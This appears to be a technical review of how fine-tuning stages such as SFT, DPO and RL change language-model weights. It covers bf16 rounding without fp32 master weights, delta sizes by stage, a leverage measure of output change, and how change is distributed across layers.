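Developers can train without master weights by accident. Shiromani describes a common setup in which the developer loads the model in bf16 and then turns on the trainer's mixed-precision option. The optimizer then updates the bf16 weights directly, even though the option sounds as if it keeps a 32-bit copy.

On Qwen2.5-0.5B, 600 steps of this kind left 99% of the weights unchanged at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, 90–91% at 5 × 10⁻⁶ and 36–46% at 5 × 10⁻⁵. With fp32 master weights, the same recipe changed almost all the weights and moved the model 1.5 to 14 times further at the two lower rates. In Altaf's first round of experiments, 77–98% of the weights never changed. After Altaf switched to fp32 weights, at most 0.001% stayed the same. Altaf discarded the first results because the measured "update" was mostly an artefact of rounding.

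Only the small weights move. In a 40-step check at 5 × 10⁻⁶, Shiromani found that no weight larger than 0.003 had changed. An auditor could therefore look for such training by sorting the weights by their size in the base model and plotting the share that changed. A sharp edge, above which nothing moved, would suggest training without master weights, and the highest learning rate would be roughly 1/512 to 1/256 of the weight size at the edge. Rounding also erases weight decay when the optimizer applies it as a separate multiplication. With η = 10⁻⁵ and λ = 0.1, decay changes a weight by one part in a million, far below the 1/512 limit, so the delta would show no uniform shrinkage.

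The most detailed measurements come from robotics. In *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates*, Singh (2026) studied vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. Nine of the 12 open codebases Singh audited have a default or documented recipe that trains bf16 weights with no master copy. Four of the nine train full weight matrices this way, and the other five train LoRA adapters at learning rates high enough for steps of size η to survive rounding.

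For SmolVLA, a small model of this type, Singh calculated that 12% of the weights were too large for a step of 10⁻⁴ to change. But comparing the weights before and after every hundredth step showed that rounding had erased between 79% and 99% of the updates, because most AdamW steps are much smaller than η. At η = 10⁻⁵, rounding erased between 96% and 99.95%.

Far fewer weights stay frozen over a whole run, because a single large enough step moves a weight off its starting value. Singh looked at 40 public SmolVLA fine-tunes on Hugging Face, all trained at the default learning rate of 10⁻⁴. In six sampled matrices, a median of 22% of the entries were identical to the base model. For a model trained from scratch, the figure was 0.1%. It is therefore ordinary for a SmolVLA fine-tune to have a fifth of its entries unchanged, but that would be surprising in a large SFT delta from training with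 master weights.

The lost updates also hurt the robots' performance. On a set of simulated object-handling tasks, fp32 weights raised SmolVLA's success rate from 59.3% to 69.5% at the default learning rate and from 4.3% to 49.3% at a tenth of that rate. For the larger model π₀.₅, success rose from 89.0% to 97.7% and from 5.1% to 80.9%. The runs were short and the models at the lower rates were undertrained, so the biggest gaps are probably larger than they would be in normal use. When SmolVLA planned its movements more often, its gap at the default rate shrank to 4.2 points.

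A description of the training may not reveal any of this. The guides for π₀ and π₀.₅ in LeRobot, Hugging Face's robotics library, call their bf16 setting "mixed precision", although it stores 3.61 billion of π₀.₅'s trainable weights in bf16 with no master copy. Singh read the code for the SmolVLA default and at first judged it safe, but running it showed that 96.6 million of the 99.9 million trainable weights were in bf16, because one component had inherited the format from another's configuration.

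### Training with fp32 master weights

With master weights, training loses nothing to rounding, but the published file usually contains only a bf16 copy. An entry of the stored delta is zero whenever the total change is less than half the gap between adjacent bf16 values. The earlier random-step estimate implies that after 1,000 random steps, about 15% of weights near 0.02 would still round to their starting value at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, and about 95% would at 10⁻⁶. At the lower rate, about 37% of weights near 0.005 would round back, so two cells of a grid can differ greatly in their fraction of exact zeros just because one matrix has larger weights.

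Shiromani tested the storage explanation by repeating the DPO stage of OLMo 2 1B twice from its published recipe, with fp32 master weights. After rounding to bf16, 47.8% and 47.9% of the entries in the two final checkpoints matched the starting checkpoint, compared with 47.9% in the official release. Rounding for storage therefore accounts for essentially all of the exact zeros at this stage.

Storage also distorts the entries that aren't zero, because each one must be a whole number of gaps. Shiromani's figures imply that about half of the changed entries in the OLMo 2 DPO delta moved by exactly one gap, and that these entries account for half of the delta's energy. In the Tülu 3 DPO delta, one-gap changes make up two thirds of the changed entries and almost three quarters of the energy. The total size is still reliable, since the two repeated OLMo 2 runs came within 1% of the released relative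 norm even before rounding. Individual entries are much less reliable, because true changes of 0.6 and 1.4 gaps are both stored as one gap.

Rounding to bf16 usually does little harm to the finished model, but *Lost in the bf16 Cast* (Sahai, Raj and Srivastava, 2026) describes an exception in ternary models, whose deployed weights can only be −1, 0 or 1. Training adjusts finer-grained hidden weights, and a deployed weight changes when its hidden weight crosses a threshold. At a learning rate of about 3 × 10⁻⁶, many hidden weights finished just past the threshold, and saving the hidden weights in bf16 undid 95–96% of the counted changes in two models. One model's score on GSM8K fell from 58.8% to 0.8%, mostly because it stopped using the required answer format. The score was 47.1% when the scoring accepted the last number in any format. At much higher learning rates, rounding undid only 0.6%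 and 4% of the changes.

Rounding also matters during training, because the model computes its answers with the bf16 copy. Miahi and Belilovsky compared that copy before and after each step of reinforcement learning on maths problems, at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶. About 99% of the entries stayed the same, in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. In a run on Qwen2.5-1.5B with fp32 master weights, the unchanged share stayed above 99.4%. About 99% of the weights had non-zero gradients, so a lack of training signal does not explain the result. Their method, PULSESync, saves bandwidth by sending only the changed entries from the machines that train the model to those that generate its answers. For a 7-billion-weight model, this means sending about 140 megabytes instead of 14 gigabytes.

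This per-step figure is much higher than the exact-zero fraction of a finished delta because different weights move to a new bf16 value at different steps. Whether rounding also explains why finished reinforcement-learning deltas are sparse is a separate question.

In *Closing the BF16–FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding*, Nazemi, Rybakov and colleagues (2026) found that the delay slows reinforcement learning. They trained a 1.5-billion-weight model at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. After four steps, 98.8% of its bf16 weights were unchanged. In fp16, another 16-bit format whose values are eight times more finely spaced, 90.8% were unchanged, and the model reached the same reward in fewer rounds of training.

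Their remedy is stochastic rounding, which picks one of the two neighbouring bf16 values at random, with the nearer one more likely. If the master copy of a 0.02 weight has moved up by 10⁻⁵, about 8% of the way to the next bf16 value, the bf16 copy has about an 8% chance of taking that value. On average, the copy equals the master weight. With stochastic rounding, training was as fast as with fp16 on models with up to 30 billion weights. Doubling the learning rate also worked, but at high rewards the model's outputs drifted about 1.5 times as far from the original model's.

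*Revisiting BFloat16 Training* (2020) had already proposed stochastic rounding for training entirely in 16 bits, along with Kahan summation, which stores the rounding error in a second 16-bit number and adds it back later. Nazemi and colleagues apply stochastic rounding to the bf16 copy and keep the fp32 master weights. If a developer published such a copy, its delta would contain random one-gap changes in weights that had barely moved. It would have fewer exact zeros than with rounding to nearest, and for weights that ended at arbitrary points between two bf16 values, the average squared rounding error would be twice as large.

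When the delta is exactly zero across a whole matrix, it is more likely that the developer froze the matrix or left it out of a LoRA fine-tune than that rounding erased every update. By default, for example, SmolVLA fine-tuning trains only the part of the model that produces movements.

### The rounding floor

Rounding errors also affect a delta's singular values. Across millions of entries, they form a matrix of small noise values with thousands of weak directions, which can make the effect of training look more complex than it was. Altaf's rounding floor is the largest singular value this noise could have by itself.

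The floor works because of Weyl's inequality. The stored delta is D + E, where D is the true change and E is the rounding error. The i-th singular value of D + E is at most the i-th singular value of D plus the largest singular value of E. If D had only ten directions, the eleventh singular value of the stored delta could not exceed the largest singular value of E. Any singular value from the eleventh on that is above that level must therefore reflect a real change.

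To simulate the floor for one matrix, Altaf draws a random error for each weight, uniformly between minus half and plus half a bf16 gap. Altaf then independently draws a second set of errors for the other checkpoint. The difference between the two sets is a sample of E, and its largest singular value is the floor.

For a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix with all weights near 0.02, the entries of E have an RMS size of about 0.00005. The largest singular value of a random m × n matrix is close to its RMS entry times (√m + √n), so the floor is about 0.0045. If a delta with a relative norm of 0.1% were spread out like random noise, its largest singular value would be 0.0018, so all its directions would fall below the floor. If the same delta were concentrated entirely in one direction, its largest singular value would be 0.041, about nine times the floor.

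This simulation overstates the rounding error. When a weight barely moves, it rounds to the same value in both checkpoints and the errors cancel, but the simulation treats them as independent. Also, when training starts from a published bf16 file, the starting weights are exact bf16 values, so only the fine-tuned model has a rounding error. Leaving out the base model's simulated error lowers the noise floor by a factor of √2.

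Among the released models that Altaf tested, the floor matters only for small deltas. In most of the models, 91–100% of the directions were above it. The share was 78% for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, whose delta has a relative norm of 1.2%, 13% for the DPO stage of OLMo 2 1B, and 3% for its reinforcement learning stage. The directions below the floor may still contain real training, but counting them doesn't show how many directions the training used.

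## How far each training stage moves the weights

SFT typically moves a model's weights by 2% to 16% of their norm, while DPO and reinforcement learning move them by about 0.1%. The table lists relative norms by stage, with the checkpoint before each stage as the base. The mid-training figures come from *PRISM* (2026), a study of mid-training, which takes place between pretraining and post-training and uses a smaller, more selective mix of text.

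| Training | Models | Relative norm | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late pretraining to finished base model | Olmo 3 7B | 37–38% | Shiromani |
| Mid-training | Granite-3.3 8B | 18% | *PRISM* |
| Mid-training | Nemotron-H 8B | 11% | *PRISM* |
| SFT | Olmo 3 7B Instruct and Think | 15–16% | Shiromani |
| SFT | OLMo 2 1B | 9.8% | Altaf |
| SFT | OLMo 2 7B | 3.9% | Shiromani |
| SFT | Tülu 3 8B | 2.6% | Shiromani |
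| All post-training together | Seven SmolLM2, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models | 1.2–12.7% | Altaf |
| DPO | Zephyr 7B | 0.14% | Shiromani |
| DPO | Olmo 3 7B, Tülu 3 8B, OLMo 2 1B | 0.04–0.09% | Shiromani |
| RLVR straight from the base model | Five Olmo 3 7B RL-Zero models | 0.06–0.15% | Shiromani |
| RLVR after DPO | Olmo 3 7B, Tülu 3 8B, OLMo 2 1B and 7B | 0.03–0.11% | Shiromani |

Shiromani's pooled figures differ widely from Altaf's averages for the small stages of OLMo 2 1B but often agree with them on larger deltas. For post-training as a whole, Altaf and Shiromani report 6.2% and 6.3% for SmolLM2-1.7B, and 1.2% and 1.0% for Qwen2.5-1.5B. They differ more on Qwen2.5-0.5B, at 7.8% and 4.2%.

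Some models fall outside these ranges. The weights of ProRL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model with an unusually long reinforcement learning run, moved by 0.32%. Specialist coding and maths models can have deltas as large as the base weights.

A stage may also include more training than its name suggests. According to Ai2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B Instruct* (2025), the final model builds on an earlier checkpoint named RLVR1. The 0.053% change that Shiromani reports between the DPO checkpoint and the final model may therefore span two reinforcement learning runs.

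Most of the weight change in the table's first row comes from mid-training. The relative norm is 38% for the window that starts about 142,000 steps before the end of pretraining and 37% for the one that starts at the end. The last 100,000 steps of pretraining alone moved the weights by only 16%.

The learning rates in the Olmo 3 recipe explain most of the difference in how far the training stages move the weights. Ettinger and colleagues lowered the rate to 3 × 10⁻⁵ by the end of pretraining, then restarted it at about 2 × 10⁻⁴ for mid-training and again for long-context training. If the steps are random, those two stages should move the weights about three times as far as 100,000 steps at 3 × 10⁻⁵. The measured ratio is 2.4.

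### Learning rate and number of steps

Released training stages differ in several ways at once, so comparing them can't establish whether DPO deltas are small because of DPO itself or because developers use gentler training settings for it. Shiromani's 600-step runs on Qwen2.5-0.5B separate these explanations by using the same dataset and learning rates for SFT and DPO.

| Learning rate | SFT | DPO |
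|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.13% | 0.032% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.60% | 0.29% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.7% | 3.0% |

SFT moved the weights further than DPO at every learning rate, but only by a factor of 1.2 to 4. Raising the learning rate a hundredfold increased the SFT delta 28-fold and the DPO delta 94-fold. At the highest rate, DPO moved this model further than Tülu 3's SFT stage moved its own base. At the lowest rate, size alone would not distinguish an SFT delta from a released DPO delta.

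Developers choose very different learning rates for SFT and DPO. *WildTrace* (2026), which retrained the post-training stages of Olmo 3 7B, used 8 × 10⁻⁵ for SFT and 10⁻⁶ for both DPO and reinforcement learning. The released Instruct model's SFT delta is about 180 times as large as its DPO delta. If the release used similar rates, the learning rate accounts for a factor of 80. If the steps point in random directions, the distance moved grows with the square root of their number, so about five times as many steps in SFT as in DPO would account for the remaining factor of 2.3.

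The same estimate works on Altaf's own fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-0.5B. Three epochs of SFT (1,840 steps at a peak rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵) gave a delta with a Frobenius norm of 10.4. A later DPO run used a quarter of that rate and 570 steps. Scaling for those two differences predicts a norm of 10.4 × ¼ × √(570/1,840), or about 1.4. The measured norm was 1.37, so the change of training objective accounts for little of the difference between the two runs' norms.

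Over long runs, distance tends to grow more slowly than the square root of the number of steps. Shiromani extended the SFT run at 5 × 10⁻⁶ from 600 to 10,000 steps, and its delta grew 2.8-fold, compared with the 4.1-fold that square-root growth would give. *Representational drift in a code model* (2026) found a similar slowdown in the pretraining of the code model OpenCoder at a constant learning rate. Over intervals of 20,000 to 30,000 steps, the feed-forward matrices of one layer moved 0.65 times as far as random steps would take them early in training, but only 0.30 times as far late in training, because successive updates increasingly cancelled each other. For a long run, an estimate from the learning rate and step count is therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

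### Batch size, loss and data

Batch size has little direct effect on the distance moved per step. Shiromani ran DPO at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ with 8 pairs per batch for 600 steps and with 128 pairs per batch for 300 steps. The relative norms of the weight changes were 0.29% and 0.21%. If the steps were in random directions, halving their number would by itself reduce 0.29% to 0.21%. With a fixed amount of data, a larger batch reduces the total distance because the model takes fewer steps.

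The loss and the data also had small effects on the size of the weight change. Shiromani ran DPO on the OLMo 2 1B SFT checkpoint with either the standard loss or the released recipe's loss, which divides each answer's log-probability by its length. After 600 steps, the relative norm of the change was 0.14% with the standard loss and 0.12% with the length-normalized loss. Switching to the released preference data left the norm at 0.14%. The base model had a larger effect. The standard recipe moved Qwen2.5-0.5B by 0.30%.

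Altaf's runs cover a wider range of data. With the number of training tokens held equal, Python code moved Qwen2.5-0.5B's weights much less than instruction data did, with a norm of 6.3 against 10.4. But code files are long, so that run took only 680 steps. When Altaf trained on code for about as many steps as SFT, the norm rose to 10.1. Wikipedia text gave 12.1 and the same text with its words shuffled gave 12.3, so the weights can move as far on scrambled text as on real text. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in half the DPO pairs, which leaves no net preference to learn, also left the norm at 1.37.

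The amount of training in SFT can vary enormously. Altaf's SFT run used about 5 million tokens, while Mellum2's used 47 billion for the instruct version and 167 billion for the thinking version (*Mellum2 Technical Report*, 2026). Mellum2 was also trained with the Muon optimizer and a weight decay of 0.1. Over the roughly 20,000 steps of the thinking run, weight decay alone would shrink the weights by about 3%, which is more than the entire SFT delta of Tülu 3.

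Changing the training algorithm can have an even larger effect. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on an arithmetic game with group relative policy optimization (GRPO) and, separately, with evolution strategies. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, scores each answer against other answers to the same prompt and follows the gradient. Evolution strategies add random noise to copies of the weights, test the copies, and move the original weights towards the noise that scored better. GRPO raised accuracy from 20.5% to 74.5% with a delta of norm 1.0, while evolution strategies raised it to 75.1% with a delta of norm 87.3.

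Most of the larger delta is leftover noise. Hoy and colleagues derive that its squared norm should be about α²dT/N, where α is the learning rate, d the number of weights, T the number of iterations and N the number of noisy copies. With α = 0.00075, 4 billion weights, 100 iterations and 30 copies, the formula gives a norm of 87. For 400 iterations over four tasks, it gives about 174, and the measured norm was 173.

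### Repeating a released DPO stage

Shiromani's two repeats of the OLMo 2 1B DPO stage are the best evidence that a recipe predicts a delta's size. The published recipe makes one pass over 378,301 preference pairs in batches of 128, or 2,955 steps, with a learning rate that warms up to 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ and then decays linearly. The repeats used different data orders and gave relative norms of 0.0859% and 0.0855%, compared with 0.0852% for the released delta.

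The standard-loss DPO run above started from the same checkpoint as the released recipe and took only a fifth as many steps, but its constant learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ moved the weights 1.6 times as far. The random-step estimate also predicts a factor of 1.6.

An auditor who knows the recipe can therefore test a claimed size fairly strictly. If a publisher claimed the OLMo 2 recipe but the delta was twice as large as that recipe produces, the run would have needed about twice the learning rate or four times as many steps, assuming the steps were random. Repeating the run can settle the question with a moderate amount of compute, since each of Shiromani's repeats took 8.6 hours on two H100 GPUs. But this test covers only one stage of one small model. Without a recipe, an auditor can only compare the delta with the range for its stage, and a delta outside that range may only reflect an unusual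 learning rate.

### Leverage

A delta's size doesn't measure how much it changes the model's behaviour. To compare the two, Shiromani defines leverage as the output change from a delta divided by the output change from a random delta of the same size.

The calculation starts with the scores the model gives each possible next token, before softmax turns them into probabilities. Let J·Δ be the rate at which these scores change as the weights start to move along the delta Δ. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the spread of J·Δ across tokens matters. Its variance, weighted by the original model's token probabilities, gives the change in predictions for a small move:

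KL ≈ ½ α² Var(J·Δ)

KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. The fraction of the delta applied is α, so α = 1 gives the finished derivative. The next step is to average over many positions in a text and divide by the squared relative norm r:

c(Δ) = ½ · average of Var(J·Δ) / r²

Leverage is then c(Δ) divided by the average c for random Gaussian directions from the same starting checkpoint:

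ρ = c(Δ) / average c(random)

For the OLMo 2 1B DPO delta, ρ is 1,452. Because KL grows with the square of distance, a random delta would need to be about 38 (√1,452) times as large to change the predictions as much. The table gives this equivalent size for several other deltas, but the values for large deltas are rough because the formula is only accurate for small moves.

| Delta | Relative norm | Leverage | Random change with the same effect |
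|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, end of pretraining to base model | 37% | 0.78 | 33% |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct, SFT | 16% | 5.7 | 39% |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct, DPO | 0.088% | 6,165 | 6.9% |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct, RLVR | 0.11% | 665 | 2.8% |
| Tülu 3 8B, DPO | 0.084% | 22,570 | 13% |
| Zephyr 7B, DPO | 0.14% | 378 | 2.7% |

Across all the released models, leverage is 5.4 to 5.7 for SFT, about 390 to 1,500 for RLVR, and 378 to 22,570 for DPO. On ordinary prose, long stretches of pretraining have a leverage of about 1. A DPO delta with a relative norm below a thousandth can therefore change predictions about as much as a random weight change with a relative norm of 13%. A random change of similar size ruined Qwen3-0.6B's maths in Altaf's test.

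Despite DPO's high leverage, a rough estimate is that SFT changed the Olmo 3 Instruct model's predictions about 30 times as much as DPO did, although SFT's delta was 180 times as large. The estimate compares the squares of the last column, which are roughly proportional to the total change in predictions if random changes have similar effects at each starting checkpoint.

### Why leverage falls with distance

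Part of the gap between SFT and DPO arises because SFT moves the weights further. In an SFT run at the lowest learning rate, Shiromani found that leverage fell from 267 to 35 as the relative norm r grew from 0.024% to 0.13%. Leverage fell roughly as r⁻¹·³, so the total change in predictions grew roughly as r⁰·⁷. At that rate, doubling the distance multiplies the total change by about 1.6, compared with 4 if leverage were constant. When the SFT and DPO runs on this model had both moved the weights by 0.1%, DPO's leverage was only two to four times as high as SFT's.

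Shiromani's model of pretraining offers an explanation. When noise moves the weights too far in directions that strongly affect predictions, the gradient soon pushes them back, but noise accumulates in directions that hardly matter. Over a long run, this accumulated noise makes up more and more of the delta, whose leverage approaches that of a random change. The model predicts the fall in leverage but not how slowly the weights move.

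Some runs don't follow this pattern. Leverage stayed between 200 and 320 in short GRPO runs on maths problems, and between 480 and 620 across 13 released checkpoints from OLMo 2 1B's RLVR stage. It also stayed level or rose in DPO runs with the length-normalized loss and small batches.

The recipe also affects leverage, but the settings that matter are different from those that determine size. At a relative norm of 0.084%, the released OLMo 2 DPO recipe had a leverage of about 1,500, while the standard recipe had 237 to 311, so two DPO deltas of equal size can have very different effects on the model. Replacing the length-normalized loss with the standard one reduced leverage by a factor of 5.5 to 7.3. With the released loss and data at a constant learning rate, cutting the batch from 128 pairs to 8 reduced leverage about fourfold. Using different preference data reduced it by a factor of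 1.8.

### Limits of leverage

Leverage depends on the text used to measure it. The RLVR delta of OLMo 2 1B has a leverage of 1,354 on maths problems and 77 on Wikipedia text. The long pretraining windows have a leverage of about 1 on prose, but even they reach 25 on some maths text. A few positions can also account for much of the average. For the released deltas, the top 1% of positions contribute between 11% and 44% of the total.

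Training precision also affects leverage. At the same relative norm of 0.2%, SFT had a leverage of 6.8 without fp32 master weights and 32 with them. Most of Shiromani's controlled runs used models with 0.5 or 1 billion weights and at most three seeds, although single runs on Qwen2.5-7B showed the same decline.

Leverage measures how much the predictions change, but not whether the change is useful. Benchmarks partly measure usefulness. In *PRISM*, mid-training moved the weights of Granite-3.3 8B by 18% and raised its average score on six maths, coding and science benchmarks from 11.2 to 29.5. Reinforcement learning then moved the weights by about 0.03% and raised the average to as much as 41.8. It helped much less without mid-training. Run directly on the base model, it moved the weights by a similar amount, 0.04%, but the final maths scores were about 37 points lower than with mid-training.

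The effect of a small delta also depends on the behaviour. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) compared how personas affected models' responses before and after each stage. In Olmo 3, those effects changed by 89% of their previous size during SFT and by 87% during DPO, although the 7B models' DPO deltas are hundreds of times smaller than their SFT deltas. Recall in OLMo 2 7B followed weight movement more closely. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), failures on a 400-item recall test fell from 194 to 58 after SFT, then to 49 after DPO and 48 after RLVR.

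## How change is spread over the depth of the network

Papers on fine-tuning often report that SFT changes later layers more than earlier ones, and two surveys of weight changes support this. In Zhao and colleagues' fine-tune of OLMo 2 13B, the raw norm of the attention change roughly doubles between the early layers and the last, with the rise starting only after the midpoint. For *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) trained 1,070 SFT models from 12 base models of about 7 billion weights each, using ten datasets and both full fine-tuning and LoRA. The weight changes again grew towards the output.

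Zhao and colleagues suggest that the training signal is strongest at the output and weakens as it travels back to the early layers. If they used AdamW, this can't be the whole explanation, because the size of an AdamW step hardly depends on the size of the gradient. Under AdamW, a later layer moves further only if its gradients are more consistent from one step to the next. Wang (2026), in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, found almost no correlation (−0.12) between gradient size and the amount of change across the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B. However, Wang measured the gradients on 12 generic texts, because Google has not published the instruct model's training data.

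The J-shaped curve also comes from a very light fine-tune. Its RMS change is about 0.05% of a typical weight (0.02), far less than in released SFT stages.

### Profiles of larger and released models

Change looks more even across layers when measured by relative norms. Wang compared eight base models with their released instruct versions, averaging the relative norms of all the matrices and norm vectors in each layer. The table lists six of the eight pairs.

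| Model | Layers | Relative norm, lowest to highest layer |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 32 | 0.4–1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 1–2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 4–5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 26 | 4–8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | 10–12% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 12–17% |

The models differ from one another far more than the layers within any one model do. The exact values are somewhat uncertain, since Wang reports Mistral's average as 0.6% in one table and 1.6% in another.

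In Llama 3.2 1B, the first and last layers changed most. In Gemma 2 2B, the pattern depends on the measure. The relative norm peaks at about 6% in layers 5 to 14 and falls to 2.2% near the output, but the cosines suggest that the later layers moved further. The average of 1 − cosine is 0.00071 for the first 12 layers and 0.00113 for the last 14, which correspond to relative norms of about 3.8% and 4.8% under the orthogonal formula. Gemma is therefore a poor example of either a middle peak or a late rise.

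Larger models also show fairly even profiles. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (Lee, Yu and colleagues, 2026) covers six sets of Ministral, Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 14 billion weights. Each set has a base model, an instruct model and a model trained for reasoning. The relative norms were spread across the layers in both the instruct and the reasoning models.

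*The Weight of Silence* (2026) gives raw norms for two chess-training recipes on a 40-layer model. The average norm is 13% higher in layers 20–27 than in layers 0–7 for one recipe and 16% higher for the other. This rise is much smaller than the doubling in OLMo 2 13B.

A mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some of the feed-forward experts, has a steeper profile. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* reports that more than half of the squared change in the 16-bit release of the 120-billion-weight Nemotron fine-tune is in the last third of the model. If the adapted weights are spread evenly over depth, the RMS change in that third is at least 1.4 times that in the other two thirds. This delta is unusually small, with a relative norm of 0.003% in the adapted modules, and it contains only the part of a LoRA update that survived rounding.

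Other kinds of training can produce a peak before the last layer. After continued pretraining on Tibetan, the gate projections in layers 21–23 had the largest raw changes outside the embeddings and output head, according to *Adapting Large Language Models to Low-Resource Tibetan*. The profile can also depend on when training stops. *LayerCheck* (2026) tracked updates to Qwen2.5-7B and found that layers change at different rates at different points in training.

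### Weight changes and activation changes

Changes in weights and changes in activations can have very different profiles across layers, though many papers treat them as the same finding. The residual stream carries early changes forward, so activations at a given depth reflect all the weight changes before it. If fine-tuning alters what each layer adds to the stream by the same amount but in unrelated directions, the accumulated change grows with the square root of depth, so it is twice as large after 32 layers as after 8.

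Activation changes also depend on the text, even when the weight delta is the same. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) compared Gemma 2 9B with its instruct version. The two models' activations were similar at every depth on web text, but much less similar in the later layers on prompts that test instruction following.

Zhao and colleagues report a correlation of −0.79 across layers between the weight change in OLMo 2 13B and the cosine similarity of the activations. But they compared activations using official checkpoints rather than their own fine-tunes, so the two sets of measurements may come from different training runs.

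*Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (Billa, 2026) reports the most systematic measurements of activation change, from 240 fine-tunes on 15 models. Most of the runs used models with 110 to 350 million weights, and the largest model had 6.9 billion. Billa recorded activations on 290 short texts at seven depths, before and after training. The main measure, Procrustes distance, is the difference that remains after one set of activations is rotated to match the other as closely as possible. It ranges from 0 for activations that match after rotation to 1.41 for unrelated ones. A line fitted through the seven distances has a positive slope if activation change grows towards the output.

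The slope was positive in 189 of 190 standard runs, which cover 38 combinations of model and training objective under five training setups. Two of the setups favour a positive slope. One freezes the lower half of the layers, which almost guarantees it, and the other gives lower layers smaller learning rates. The remaining three setups are better evidence, and 113 of their 114 runs had a positive slope. The exception had a nearly flat slope of −0.03.

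How sharply the change rises depends on the architecture. The last of the seven depths accounts for 98% of the total activation change in GPT-2 medium and nearly all of it in OPT-125m, but 47% in Pythia-160m and 41% in BERT-base.

### The equal-step experiment

Later layers might show more activation change only because training moves their weights further. To test this, Billa rescaled the update to every layer after each AdamW step. If u is the step that AdamW proposes for a layer with weights W, the rule is

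W ← W + τ (‖W‖ / ‖u‖) u

with τ = 0.001. Each layer then moves by exactly 0.1% of its own norm per step, in the direction that AdamW chose. For a layer with a norm of 100, the rule enlarges a step of 0.02 fivefold and shrinks a step of 0.4 to a quarter, so both become 0.1.

The table gives the slopes for four models, first under standard training and then under equal-step training. In sequential models such as Llama, the feed-forward block receives the attention block's output, while in parallel models both blocks take the same residual stream as input and the model adds their outputs. The first two objectives train the model to predict text. SimCSE and Barlow Twins train the vector that represents a whole passage, so that two versions of the same passage get similar vectors.

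| Model | Design | Next token | Masked span | SimCSE | Barlow Twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125m | sequential | 0.21 → 0.30 | 0.19 → 0.39 | 0.33 → −0.23 | 0.30 → 0.35 |
| GPT-2 medium | sequential | 0.51 → 0.61 | 0.44 → 0.60 | 0.85 → −0.01 | 0.65 → 0.38 |
| Pythia-160m | parallel | 0.13 → 0.00 | 0.18 → 0.02 | 0.42 → −0.11 | 0.28 → −0.24 |
| CodeGen-350M | parallel | 0.27 → 0.16 | 0.31 → 0.16 | 0.40 → −0.15 | 0.28 → −0.16 |

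For text prediction, equal steps made the slope steeper in both sequential models. In the parallel models, the slope roughly halved in CodeGen and almost vanished in Pythia. With SimCSE, the slope was no longer positive in any of the four models, and with Barlow Twins, it was no longer positive in the two parallel ones. BERT-base, a sequential model that reads text in both directions, kept a positive slope for all four objectives tested.

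Billa attributes the collapses to very small gradients in the early layers. In left-to-right models, SimCSE and Barlow Twins give those layers almost no signal, so enlarging the layers' update steps mostly adds noise.

The difference between the two designs does not hold at a larger scale. For next-token training, the equal-step slope was 0.10 in OPT-1.3B and 0.27 in Pythia-1.4B, so at this size the parallel model had the steeper slope. Billa didn't test equal steps on instruction tuning, reinforcement learning, or any model with more than 1.4 billion weights.

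Layers that take equal-sized steps can also end up with deltas of different sizes. After 1,000 steps, each 0.1% of its norm, a layer has moved by about 3% of its norm if the steps point in random directions, and by 100% if they all point the same way. A slope that remains under the control could therefore still come from later layers having moved further overall.

### A fine-tune that changed early layers most

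Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization*, found the opposite profile in Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. The base model can continue passages from well-known books word for word, but the instruct version almost never does. To restore this ability, they trained rank-16 LoRA adapters in all 80 layers on 1,000 passages from other books. The resulting model's continuations of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* had a median similarity of 0.91 to the original text.

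About 14% of the weights changed by more than 1% of their original size, and about 0.15% changed by more than 100%. These large relative changes were mostly in the earliest layers, and more often in attention than in feed-forward matrices.

Ma and colleagues conclude that sparse, highly localized updates were enough. But a small change spread over every weight would give almost the same counts, because some weights are close to zero and even a tiny update is large by comparison. If the weights and updates are independent and both follow a bell curve centred on zero, then the share of weights whose relative change exceeds t is

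(2/π) arctan(r / t)

where r is the relative norm. With r = 0.22%, the formula gives 14% of weights above t = 1% and 0.14% above t = 100%, very close to the measured values. So the counts fit an ordinary, diffuse update with a relative norm of about 0.2%.

At high thresholds the share is proportional to r, so the concentration in early layers probably reflects larger relative norms there, though having more weights near zero would also raise those layers' counts. This is a single adapter on a single model, but it shows that ordinary LoRA training can produce a profile weighted towards the early layers.

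### The layers that change most are not always the most important

Where the weights change most is a poor guide to which layers produce the new behaviour. In Harada and colleagues' models, the weights change most near the output, but the correlation between weight change and benchmark gains is highest about 60% of the way through the network. This is only a correlation, but experiments that alter or replace particular layers also suggest that the new behaviour comes from layers other than those that changed most.

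Lee and colleagues copied a span of neighbouring layers from each reasoning model into the matching instruct model without further training. They chose the span, 15–35% of the layers, by finding where reasoning training had altered how a layer's activations relate to those in the rest of the network. These locations had almost no correlation with the size of the weight change (median rank correlation −0.014). On average, the copied layers raised accuracy by 3.2 percentage points on 87 maths problems and by 4.2 and 5.1 points on two harder competition sets. Spans of the same width placed at peaks in weight change gave lower accuracy than the chosen spans in all 18 comparisons.

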